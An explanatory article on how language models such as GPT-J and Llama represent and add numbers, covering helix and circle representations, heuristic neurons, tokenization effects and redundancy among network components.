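The matrix C assigns each of the nine values in the brackets a direction in the residual stream. With only one circle, the steady movement along the line would stretch it into an ordinary helix, like a spring, but here four circles share the line. The circle of period 2 is just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

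On each circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, as in the clock. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, which is the angle for 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, 5, and the circle of period 100 places the answer near 95. But 100 is a multiple of the other three periods, so 95 and 195 share a point on every circle, and only the line distinguishes them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports this kind of ambiguity in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers copied the internal sum from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose.

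Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. They included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The spike at period 2 appears when they analyse 360 numbers but not 361, because a Fourier transform of an odd number of values has no wave of exactly that period. They kept period 2 because it mattered in their later experiments.

To fit the helix, they first used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each vector to the 100 directions in which the vectors vary most. They then used linear regression to find the matrix C that best reproduced the reduced vectors. They only used numbers up to 99 because the linear trend breaks at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. About half of the sums are still 100 or more.

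A model could in principle add with the line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this using the best straight line through GPT-J's number vectors, which had an R² of 0.997. Adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got over 80% right. Even with an R² that high, the typical error is about 1.6 on numbers from 0 to 99, enough to make most answers wrong. On the circle of period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so small errors are much less likely to change the answer.

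### Patching in the fitted helix

A formula can fit a model's vectors well without capturing what the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore took a sum a + b, ran GPT-J on it with a different first number, replaced the vector at that number's position with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b increased. They compared the helix with a's real vector and with three other approximations of it: the nine strongest PCA directions, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. PCA is a general-purpose baseline because it uses no knowledge of numbers.

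They repeated the test on five more tasks. The table gives each summary's effect at its best layer as a share of the real vector's effect at its own best layer.

| Task | PCA | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
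| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix clearly beats PCA, and most of its effect comes from the circles. The shares above 100% in the remainder task mean little, because even the real vector raised the logit by only 0.98 there, compared with 8.34 for addition. The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation, and on division a polynomial does as well as the helix. The equation result is the most surprising of the three because the answer is just *a*, so GPT-J relies on something the helix leaves out even when it only has to repeat a number.

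Several checks suggest that the result for addition isn't an accident of fitting. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers beat PCA on the remaining 20%. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no useful effect. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. The fitted helix also worked well for the input numbers in Pythia and Llama.

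Wave-like number vectors are common in other models, but a model can add accurately without them. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify a number from its embedding, then tested them on numbers held out from training. A probe built from sine and cosine waves was almost perfect on most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which got only 0.05% of additions wrong even though its embeddings have little of the wave pattern. The probes covered only the embeddings, so the model's later layers may still build circles.

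Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the probes to later layers and found the same kind of code in almost all of them. When a model got a problem wrong, they pushed its internal activity towards the wave pattern for the right answer, which corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. They conclude that the precision of the waves determines a model's accuracy. But their intervention supplied the right answer, so it mainly shows that later layers can use an answer in this form.

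### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers in four stages:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the "=" position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

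The main evidence is the helix for a + b. In patching tests at the "=" position, a nine-term helix sometimes did better than 27 PCA directions. To assign components to stages, the researchers separated each component's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components. MLP layers 14 to 18 act mostly through later components, and the a + b helix describes their output better with each layer. From layer 19 onwards, more of the output affects the logits directly.

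Attention plays a smaller part. Patching in 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads restored 84% of the effect of patching in all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted the 20 by what they read and write:

| Class | Heads | Main layers | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b heads | 11 | 9 to 14 | Copy the helices for a and b to "=" |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15 to 18 | Pass on the helices for a, b and a + b to later MLP layers |
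| a + b heads | 5 | 24 to 26 | Send the a + b helix from earlier MLP layers to the logits |

The researchers tested the classes by restricting the first and last groups to the output that their labels allow, and the 20 heads kept almost 80% of their effect. With no mixed heads allowed, 70% remained, so the classes are useful but not exact. The a + b heads may also help explain why late attention layers in GPT-2-XL seemed to work out the last digit, since a head can pass on a result that earlier MLP layers have computed.

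The last part of the analysis concerns single neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough for it to solve 80% of the problems when the rest had their average activity. Before its non-linear function, each of these neurons computes a sum of inputs, and the researchers fitted that sum with waves in a, b and a + b:

N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ · t + Σ_T c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ], where t is a, b or a + b, and T is 2, 5, 10 or 100

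The formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron and has to describe 10,000 sums. Replacing the neurons' real values with the fitted ones preserved roughly 75% of their normal performance. The terms in a and b dominate the fits in layers 14 to 18, and the terms in a + b dominate from layer 19, which supports the order of the stages well. The fit is looser than the one Nanda and colleagues found in their small network.

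### The missing multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find out how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices. The clock algorithm uses products such as cos(2πa/T) · cos(2πb/T). They suggest the MLP layers compute these products, but they could not isolate the multiplication in the model.

Without that step, the evidence doesn't establish that GPT-J uses the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm also produces a point at the summed angle. Even a model that looked up 36 + 59 in a table might represent the result as a helix, if it represents 95 that way everywhere else. The a + b helix is strong evidence about how GPT-J represents its answer, but much weaker evidence about how it computes that answer.

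The account is weaker still for Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition. Its input numbers fit the helix, but at the "=" position the a + b helix recovers much less of the real vector's effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's neurons, which multiply two responses together, bias the model towards other methods, and that the clock may be one of several methods it uses at the same time. *Arithmetic in the Wild* later found that Llama represents sums on circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in layer 18, where its 28 addition neurons are. The earlier helix had no circles of period 20 or 50, which may account for part of the poor fit.

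Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46% were too small by 10 and 28% were too large by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final stage, because GPT-J's logits often follow a wave of period 10, which also favours the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer. Failures to carry would also make answers too small by 10, but mainly when the units digits add up to 10 or more, and they found no significant link between such sums and these errors.

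### Spikes without separate groups

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of its five authors with the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, showed that spikes in a spectrum are much weaker evidence than they seem. It found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, but also in word vectors that predate the transformer and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers such as 50 more often than 49 or 51, so the counts rise and fall with these periods.

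Fu and colleagues then asked whether a linear probe could work out a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Here T is the number of possible remainders. A κ of 0 means chance performance and 100% means perfect performance. The team trained several models with up to about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They included two kinds of network that read text one token at a time, the older LSTM and the newer Gated DeltaNet.

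| Source of the number vectors | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ, odd or even | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |
| Raw counts | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |

The LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, yet the probe could not identify the last digit at all. Fu and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. If the embeddings contain no wave of period T or its harmonics (the shorter waves that also fit exactly into T), no linear probe can find the remainder after division by T. But embeddings can contain arbitrarily strong waves of these periods and still allow no linear probe to do noticeably better than guessing.

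Their proof uses embeddings that consist of a single number:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (number of full tens in n)

If A is 5, B is 0.03 and the numbers go up to 999, those ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can separate them easily. If B is 31 instead, 7 is at 35, 17 at 66 and 27 at 97, and numbers with every other ending are mixed in between. A linear probe then gets about 11% right, against 10% for guessing. The waves at period 10 and its harmonics are equally strong in both cases, because their strength depends only on the average position for each last digit, not on how widely the numbers with that digit are scattered.

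The LSTM's numbers were scattered in this way. When the team added residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a transformer, κ rose to 85% for whether a number was odd or even and to 39% for its last digit.

The training text also matters. Replacing every number with a random one drawn at the original frequencies preserved the spikes but reduced κ to chance. Putting sequences of numbers from other documents into each text reduced κ for the last digit from 85% to 29%. When the researchers instead prevented the transformer from relating any number to another, κ still reached 45%. So the model learns about last digits partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby.

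This criticism applies to any claim based only on a spectrum. It weakens the case for the helix much less, because Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. In eight large pre-trained models, Fu and colleagues also found κ above 98% for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In Llama-3-8B, κ was also high for remainders after division by 3, at 99.8%, although the helix doesn't include a period of 3. Arora and colleagues found no clear neurons for that remainder when they studied addition in a closely related Llama model, so a model may well store facts about numbers that it doesn't use to add.

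### How tokens shape the circles

Fu and colleagues next trained transformers only on addition, so that ordinary text could not supply the circles. The outcome depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers. With tokens for every number up to 999, a nine-digit number becomes three tokens, and the model has to compute each token of the answer as

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

If two matching tokens are 700 and 600 and no carry comes in, the answer's token is 300 and a 1 goes to the next token. Addition within a token therefore wraps around at 1000, and small networks learn circles for this kind of addition. In these runs, κ was nearly perfect for 2, 5 and 10 with both training methods the team tried. When the team placed each token's vector on a circle, its position gave the right last digit 84% of the time.

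When sums go no higher than 999, every number is a single token and no sum wraps round. In this setting, the embeddings varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and κ stayed near chance. The position on the circle gave the right last digit only 11% of the time. With one training method, the model learned to solve unseen sums from one set of starting weights but not from another. To check that the tokens were responsible rather than the length of the numbers, the researchers trained on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. The usual circles appeared only with the tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits.

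The periods a network learns depend on the number base. Training on sums in base 15 produced near-perfect κ for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16, κ stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 each split into two factors with no common divisor greater than 1, as the Chinese remainder theorem requires, while 16 doesn't. A low κ for these remainders doesn't rule out circles, though. The base-16 network had spikes at other, seemingly arbitrary periods, as did some networks trained on single-token sums. Networks trained on addition modulo 113 also use arbitrary frequencies and add perfectly.

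These results make it risky to assume that a helix found with one tokenizer also exists with another. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama-3 have a single token for each number up to 99, so one embedding can hold a number's place on a circle of period 100. A model such as Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so it has to combine a 3 and a 6 into 36 before it can place the number on such a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect this to take additional steps. The formula for c suggests that circles could still be useful, since each digit of an answer is a sum that wraps round at 10.

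Models can combine tokens into a larger number. Fu and colleagues probed the vector at the last token of numbers up to 999,999, and κ for the remainder after division by 1,000 was between 88% and 99% in seven pre-trained models. Llama-3 groups digits from the left, so it splits 12,345 into "123" and "45", and the last token alone could not have supplied the 3 in the remainder, 345.

Carries may depend more on a linear representation than on circular ones. *The Shape of Addition* proposes that a model represents the carry into each digit as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. This quantity is the total of the column sums to the digit's right, with the nearest divided by 10, the next by 100 and so on. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 12, which gives 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so there is a carry. For 147 + 252, the result is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so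 there is no carry. A little noise is enough to confuse the two, which would explain why models make so many mistakes when a column adds up to 9.

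## Whether heuristic neurons and the helix describe the same computation

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add with the clock algorithm. These conclusions seem to conflict, since both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and each also studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Each team comments only briefly on the other view. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the neuron account as "heuristics implemented by specific neurons rather than a definite algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues wrote before the helix paper appeared, but they call the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues found "only a partial view", because many other features also contribute to answers across the four operations.

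The two studies may conflict partly because they used different problems. GPT-J got most sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, which used numbers up to 99 and a short instruction, but got most wrong in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which used numbers up to 300 and no instruction. GPT-J represents numbers differently from 100 upwards, so the two teams may have seen partly different mechanisms. But they examined much the same neurons, those at the "=" position in the second half of the network, and may have described the same activity in different terms.

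### How a wave can look like a rule

The argument that heuristic neurons are components of a Fourier code, meaning a set of waves that together place a number on several circles, runs as follows:

1. Before its non-linear step, an addition neuron's input is mostly a wave in a + b with one period.
2. The non-linear step cuts off the low part of the wave, so the neuron fires only for sums near one position in the cycle.
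3. With a short period, those sums share a remainder. With a long period, they form a range.
4. The neuron's output vector raises the scores of answers at the same position in the cycle.
5. Such a neuron therefore passes the test for a heuristic neuron, even though it is one component of a Fourier code.

Take an invented neuron with a period of 5:

activity = max(0, cos(2π(a + b)/5))

| Remainder of a + b after division by 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
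|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

On a grid with one number on each axis, this neuron produces a bright diagonal stripe at every fifth sum, with a dim stripe on either side. Of the 90,601 additions that use numbers from 0 to 300, 18,121 have a sum divisible by 5. These same additions activate the neuron most, so it scores 1.0 on the rule "the answer is divisible by 5", above the 0.6 that Nikankin and colleagues require. Someone applying their test would record a remainder rule and have no reason to mention a wave.

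A slow wave can produce a rule about size or the tens digit. Suppose a neuron follows a cosine wave of period 100 that peaks at 64.5, and fires only when the cosine is above 0.95. It then fires for sums from 60 to 69, from 160 to 169, and so on, which matches the rule "6 in the tens place".

Neuron 2919 in layer 31 of Llama-3-8B, one of the examples Nikankin and colleagues list, fits this description closely. It matched "6 in the tens place", and the number tokens it promotes most include 63, 164, 263, 363, 464, 663 and 963. All of its top ten end in 63 or 64, as one would expect from a wave of period 100 that peaks there.

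Other examples fit less well. The neuron in the same layer whose top ten tokens run from 250 to 259 would also promote numbers around 55 and 155 if it followed a wave of period 100. The subtraction neuron for answers between 150 and 180 has the same problem. To respond to only one range, a neuron would have to combine several waves, or a wave with the straight-line part of the helix.

That possibility makes the argument harder to test, because enough waves added together can reproduce any pattern on a finite grid. The claim is informative only if a few waves are enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for GPT-J's neurons supports the claim, because it preserved most of the neurons' performance with four periods. However, waves in a + b dominate only in the later layers, so the first premise is doubtful for earlier neurons.

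The evidence about output vectors is mixed too. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a GPT-J neuron's effect on the answers' scores often has the same period as its strongest input wave, but simple sine curves did not fit those effects well. They also noticed that the Llama neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study activated in different patterns from the GPT-J neurons they had studied, and took this as a sign that Llama uses a modified method.

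### How Llama adds six months to August

The best evidence on Llama comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a May 2026 study by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and found that it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then turns 14 into February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months on a circle, so Llama could in principle have moved half a turn from August to February instead.

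Llama's errors were an early clue that it might not add months simply by moving around a circle. The study used offsets of up to twenty-four months. Llama answered every question correctly when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55% when they added up to more than 12, so that the answer fell in a later year. On a circle, moving from November to February is no harder than moving from January to April.

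To find where the calculation happens, the team used distributed alignment search. This method learns directions in the residual stream so that swapping activations along only those directions between two prompts changes one chosen quantity. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. For months, eight directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream were enough.

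When the researchers swapped either the starting point or the offset just before the MLP in layer 18, in questions about months, weekdays and hours, Llama gave the predicted answer in 93% to 99% of cases. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and they could swap the answer instead. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in this MLP. The researchers couldn't find a circle of months at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after Llama had combined the inputs.

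To test what Llama had computed by then, the team patched its internal answer from one task into another. When they copied the answer from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", the 14th month if you count past December, regardless of the original question. In layer 18, this patching produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly on its own.

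In the reverse transfer, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made Llama output 14. Across the months questions, Llama output the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and it never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September. The layer therefore holds an ordinary sum that has not yet wrapped round at 12.

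Llama often computed the correct sum even when its final answer was wrong. It fails on "twenty months after October", for example, but patching can reveal the correct sum, 30. The researchers recovered the correct sum in 63% of their interventions on questions Llama had answered wrongly, so many of its errors must arise later, when it converts the sum into a month.

The results for weekdays are less clear. Transfers from weekday questions gave sums that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. In another experiment, numbering the days from Saturday as 0 worked best, which makes Monday 2. The team doesn't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

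### Twenty-eight neurons in one layer

Feucht and colleagues next searched layer 18 for the neurons that produce the sum. They measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the directions that carry the answer, and kept the 28 neurons that scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. These make up about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The same procedure found 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of those were among the 28.

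The team then measured accuracy after removing the 28 neurons, after removing all the other neurons in the layer, and after reversing the sign of the 28 neurons' activity. The figures for months, weekdays and hours cover offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | 28 removed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 3% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% |
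| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% |

These 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to addition. The other layers stayed intact in every test, so the 86% doesn't mean that the neurons can add by themselves.

The researchers averaged each neuron's activity over all problems with the same sum. These averages rose and fell regularly as the sum increased, and the neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers also trained linear probes to find the circles on which Llama represents sums, trying every period up to 150. Each neuron's output vector lay closest to the circle with the same period as its activity. This supports the fourth premise of the argument for Llama, at least in this layer. The match is more convincing because the selection procedure didn't depend on periods.

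The groups of neurons resemble those in the small modular-addition network of He and colleagues, where each neuron also has a single frequency. But Llama's periods suit base-10 numbers, even when the question is about a cycle of 7, 12 or 24.

### A product of two rules

Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two responses, and Feucht and colleagues examined each response separately. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons mainly use one response for the starting hour and the other for the offset. In neuron 8887, one response is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and the other is strong when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as 6 or 11.

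One can describe this neuron as a pair of remainder rules, or as an entry in a lookup table for "multiple of 5 plus remainder 1". One can also describe it as the product of a wave in a and a wave in b, which is the step of the clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. With w = 2π/5, such a product equals

cos wa · cos wb = ½ cos w(a+b) + ½ cos w(a−b)

The second term depends on the difference between the numbers, so a single product can't isolate the sum. If a second neuron contributes −sin wa · sin wb in the same direction, the unwanted terms cancel and cos w(a+b) remains. This may be one reason Llama has several neurons for most periods.

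For plain sums such as "18 + 4 =", however, both responses of each of the 28 neurons depend on both numbers. The team suggests that the numbers are already partly combined by that stage, because swapping one of them before layer 18 worked in only 62% to 64% of plain additions. The multiplication is therefore easiest to see in questions about time.

### Working out 18 + 4 on four circles

The study's main example of the neurons working together is "four hours after 18:00". On each circle, the angle for 22 is the sum of the angles for 18 and 4.

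| Period | 18 | 4 | Sum, which is the angle for 22 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, or 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396°, or 36° | 2 |

Each neuron's output vector acts like an arrow on the circle for its period. The neuron's activity sets the arrow's length, and negative activity reverses its otherwise fixed direction. The arrows for one period add up to a single arrow that points roughly to the answer's position. When the team changed the starting hour and kept the offset the same, the combined arrow of the six neurons with period 5 rotated roughly in step with the answer.

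The neurons' combined output can most strongly support an answer that no individual neuron supports most. Suppose two equally active neurons have arrows at 72° and 216° on the circle of period 5, the positions for remainders 1 and 3. Their sum points to 144°, the position for remainder 2. If each arrow supports an answer in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the answer's position, the totals are 0.62 for remainder 2, 0.19 each for remainders 1 and 3, and −0.5 each for remainders 0 and 4. Listing the neurons as rules for "remainder 1" and "remainder 3" would leave out that together they support remainder 2 most.

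The large circles locate numbers only roughly. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart on a circle of period 100, but on opposite sides of a circle of period 2. Goodfire took part in this research, and its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, suggests that this is why Llama uses small circles as well as large ones. The summary also compares the method to a residue number system, though the periods here share factors.

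Two neurons have a period of 2. One fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other fires when two even numbers give an even sum. They push the residual stream in opposite directions. When the team removed only these two neurons while the model answered questions about months, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring months with the wrong parity, such as from February to January and March.

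The Fourier account fits these parity neurons' effect on the output, but it fits the inputs that activate them less well. The "even" neuron fires only when both numbers are even, although two odd numbers also have an even sum. A pure wave in a + b would treat both cases alike. In this respect, the neuron resembles a heuristic that covers only some of the relevant cases.

Even so, Llama's rules for addition are hard to call unrelated in the case of these 28 neurons, because one short recipe covers them. For each period, the neurons combine the positions of the two numbers and mark the position of their sum. The fifteen invented remainder neurons had the same kind of connection, which Nikankin and colleagues did not find by sorting neurons into types. But the recipe describes 28 neurons in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for addition has 3,200 neurons in 16 layers. Extending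 the conclusion to the rest would require fitting waves to them as well.

### What the circles leave unexplained

The four circles in the example can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42, because 20 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10 and so all three numbers share a position on every circle. The neurons with periods of 50 and 100 could separate them, but were almost inactive on this question. Something else must help Llama answer 22:00 rather than 02:00.

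The selection may have missed neurons with long periods. When the researchers kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the new errors in addition occurred when both numbers were large. We would expect this if the layer got the last digits right but had too little information about size.

The steering results are another weak point. To test whether Llama uses the circles, the team moved its internal sum to a new position on each one and checked whether the answer changed to match. On average it did, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Even then, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire calls the resulting account "compelling, but incomplete". Other parts of the network probably carry information about the sum that this intervention doesn't change.

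The study also leaves out the last step, from 14 to February. It covers only one model and only forward questions, not ones like "four months before July". Another model could plausibly add differently, since Fu and colleagues found that networks trained on single-token sums don't reliably learn these circles.

Several of Nikankin and colleagues' rules don't obviously correspond to positions on the circles. All six periods divide 100, so numbers that differ by 100 share a position on every circle. But 13 is a multiple of 13 and 113 isn't, so the multiplication neuron for multiples of 13 can't depend on these circles alone. The same is true of the subtraction neuron for answers divisible by 8, because 192 is divisible by 8 and 92 isn't.

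A circle of period 8 would not fully explain that subtraction neuron either. The ten tokens the neuron promotes most include 96, 192, 384, 576 and 768. All ten are multiples of 16, and nine are multiples of 32, but a wave of period 8 would promote 8, 24 and 40 just as strongly. The neuron may respond to numbers that often appear together in text, such as screen dimensions, and pass the test for divisibility by 8 as a side effect.

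Neurons that respond to identical operands are a partial exception. In subtraction, two numbers are equal exactly when the answer is 0, so such a neuron could be detecting that answer. It would still need the straight line or a longer wave to tell 0 from 100. In division, one neuron promotes the answers 1, 2, 7 and 8, which no single wave with one of the six periods picks out.

Multiplication raises a more basic difficulty, because adding angles gives the wrong result. On the circle of period 10, 6 is at 216° and 4 is at 144°. These angles add up to a full turn, which is the position for 0, but 6 × 4 ends in 4. A model could still compute the product another way and then represent it on the same circles. Naganna and colleagues found that, within each prompt format, one linear probe could recover answers from all four operations, which is some evidence that their answers are represented in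 a shared form. A model may therefore represent most answers on the circles but compute with them only in addition and perhaps subtraction.

### Where the two accounts make different predictions

The two accounts differ on how much weak activity matters. If a neuron applies a rule, its activity matters mainly for showing whether the rule holds, so the model should still add well if each neuron has one fixed activity when its rule holds and another when it doesn't. If the neuron is part of a Fourier code, intermediate values such as 0.31 help set the direction of the combined arrow, so using two fixed values should do more damage than replacing the activity with a fitted wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activity with fitted waves in GPT-J, but neither they nor Nikankin and colleagues compared this with using fixed values.

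Feucht and colleagues reversed the signs of all 28 neurons at once, and accuracy on addition fell to 3%. Both accounts predict this collapse, because reversed neurons oppose the answers they used to support. Reversing only the neurons with periods of 2 and 10 would distinguish between the accounts. For 18 + 4, it should turn the arrow for period 10 from 72° to 252°, the position for 7, and change the parity from even to odd. The circle for period 5 would still be consistent with an answer ending in 7, because 2 and 7 share a position on it. The Fourier account therefore predicts that probability will move towards 17 and 27, while a collection of separate rules gives no reason to expect answers ending in 7.

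Digit circuits, the other proposal for unifying the rules, can also be tested against the circles. Baeumel and colleagues found that a digit group's activity is more similar when two problems have the same calculation in that column. For example, 154 + 635 and 137 + 611 both have 1 + 6 in the hundreds. For the hundreds group in layer 15, the average similarity between such pairs was 0.87, compared with 0.70 for random pairs. They did not compare 1 + 6 with 2 + 5. Because their sums are equal, those two calculations should produce similar activity if the neurons represent a position on a circle, but different activity if the neurons work like entries in a table of digit pairs.

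Baeumel and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the 100 neurons most sensitive to the units digit in addition overlapped by only 19% with those for subtraction. For the tens digit, the overlap was 9%. We would expect separate collections of rules to use separate neurons, but the Fourier account also allows this, because subtraction requires waves in a − b instead of a + b. On that account, the subtraction neurons should respond to different combinations of the inputs than the addition neurons do, but their output vectors should lie on the same circles.

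## What removing components shows when several do the same job

When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons that matched one rule, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by only 29 percentage points. Either the rule matters little or other neurons can make up for the removed ones, and we can't tell which from the drop alone.

Components or routes are redundant when each can produce the same effect. Duplicate components do the same thing at the same time, like two neurons that both promote answers between 150 and 180. Alternative routes reach the same answer by different means. For example, a pupil can find 15 + 15 by adding columns or by remembering the double. Backups contribute little until another component fails. Components that work in parallel aren't always redundant. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes to add 36 and 59, but each supplies only part of the answer,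 so neither can replace the other.

### Five neurons and one rival

Suppose five neurons each add 1 to the right answer's score, and the strongest wrong answer has a score of 2.5, which these neurons don't affect.

| Neurons removed | Right answer's score | Lead over the rival | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | Right |
| Any one | 4 | 1.5 | Right |
| Any two | 3 | 0.5 | Right |
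| Any three | 2 | −0.5 | Wrong |

A researcher who removes only one of the five neurons at a time will see that the answer stays correct and conclude that none of them matters. Removing any of the ten possible pairs also leaves the answer correct, but removing any three neurons makes the model fail.

Recording scores solves the problem here, because each removal lowers the right answer's score by exactly 1. But it doesn't help if a threshold inside the network keeps the change from reaching the scores. Suppose the five neurons feed a later neuron that fires at full strength whenever their total exceeds 2.5. Removing one or two of them then changes neither the later neuron's activity nor any logit.

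### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known backups are attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model chooses the name that ends a sentence. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the missing name is "Mary". The researchers found three heads that copy the right name to the output and called them name movers. When they removed all three at once to check that they hadn't missed any others, the difference between the logits of the two names fell by only 5%.

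After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues found other heads that now supplied the name, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names or to the wrong one. The researchers suspected that dropout was responsible, since it disables random parts of the network during training and so would favour the development of spares.

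Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds directly to the top answer's logit, with the total drop in that logit after later layers had responded.

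For most layers, the total loss was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In the middle layers, where it was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

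Some of this compensation came from late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit and lower it less when an earlier layer stops promoting that answer. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head stops both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's job.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads, several model families and ordinary text. They measured

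self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to a logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies the other components' contributions, and this would happen even if none of them could do the removed head's job.

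### Backups or counterweights

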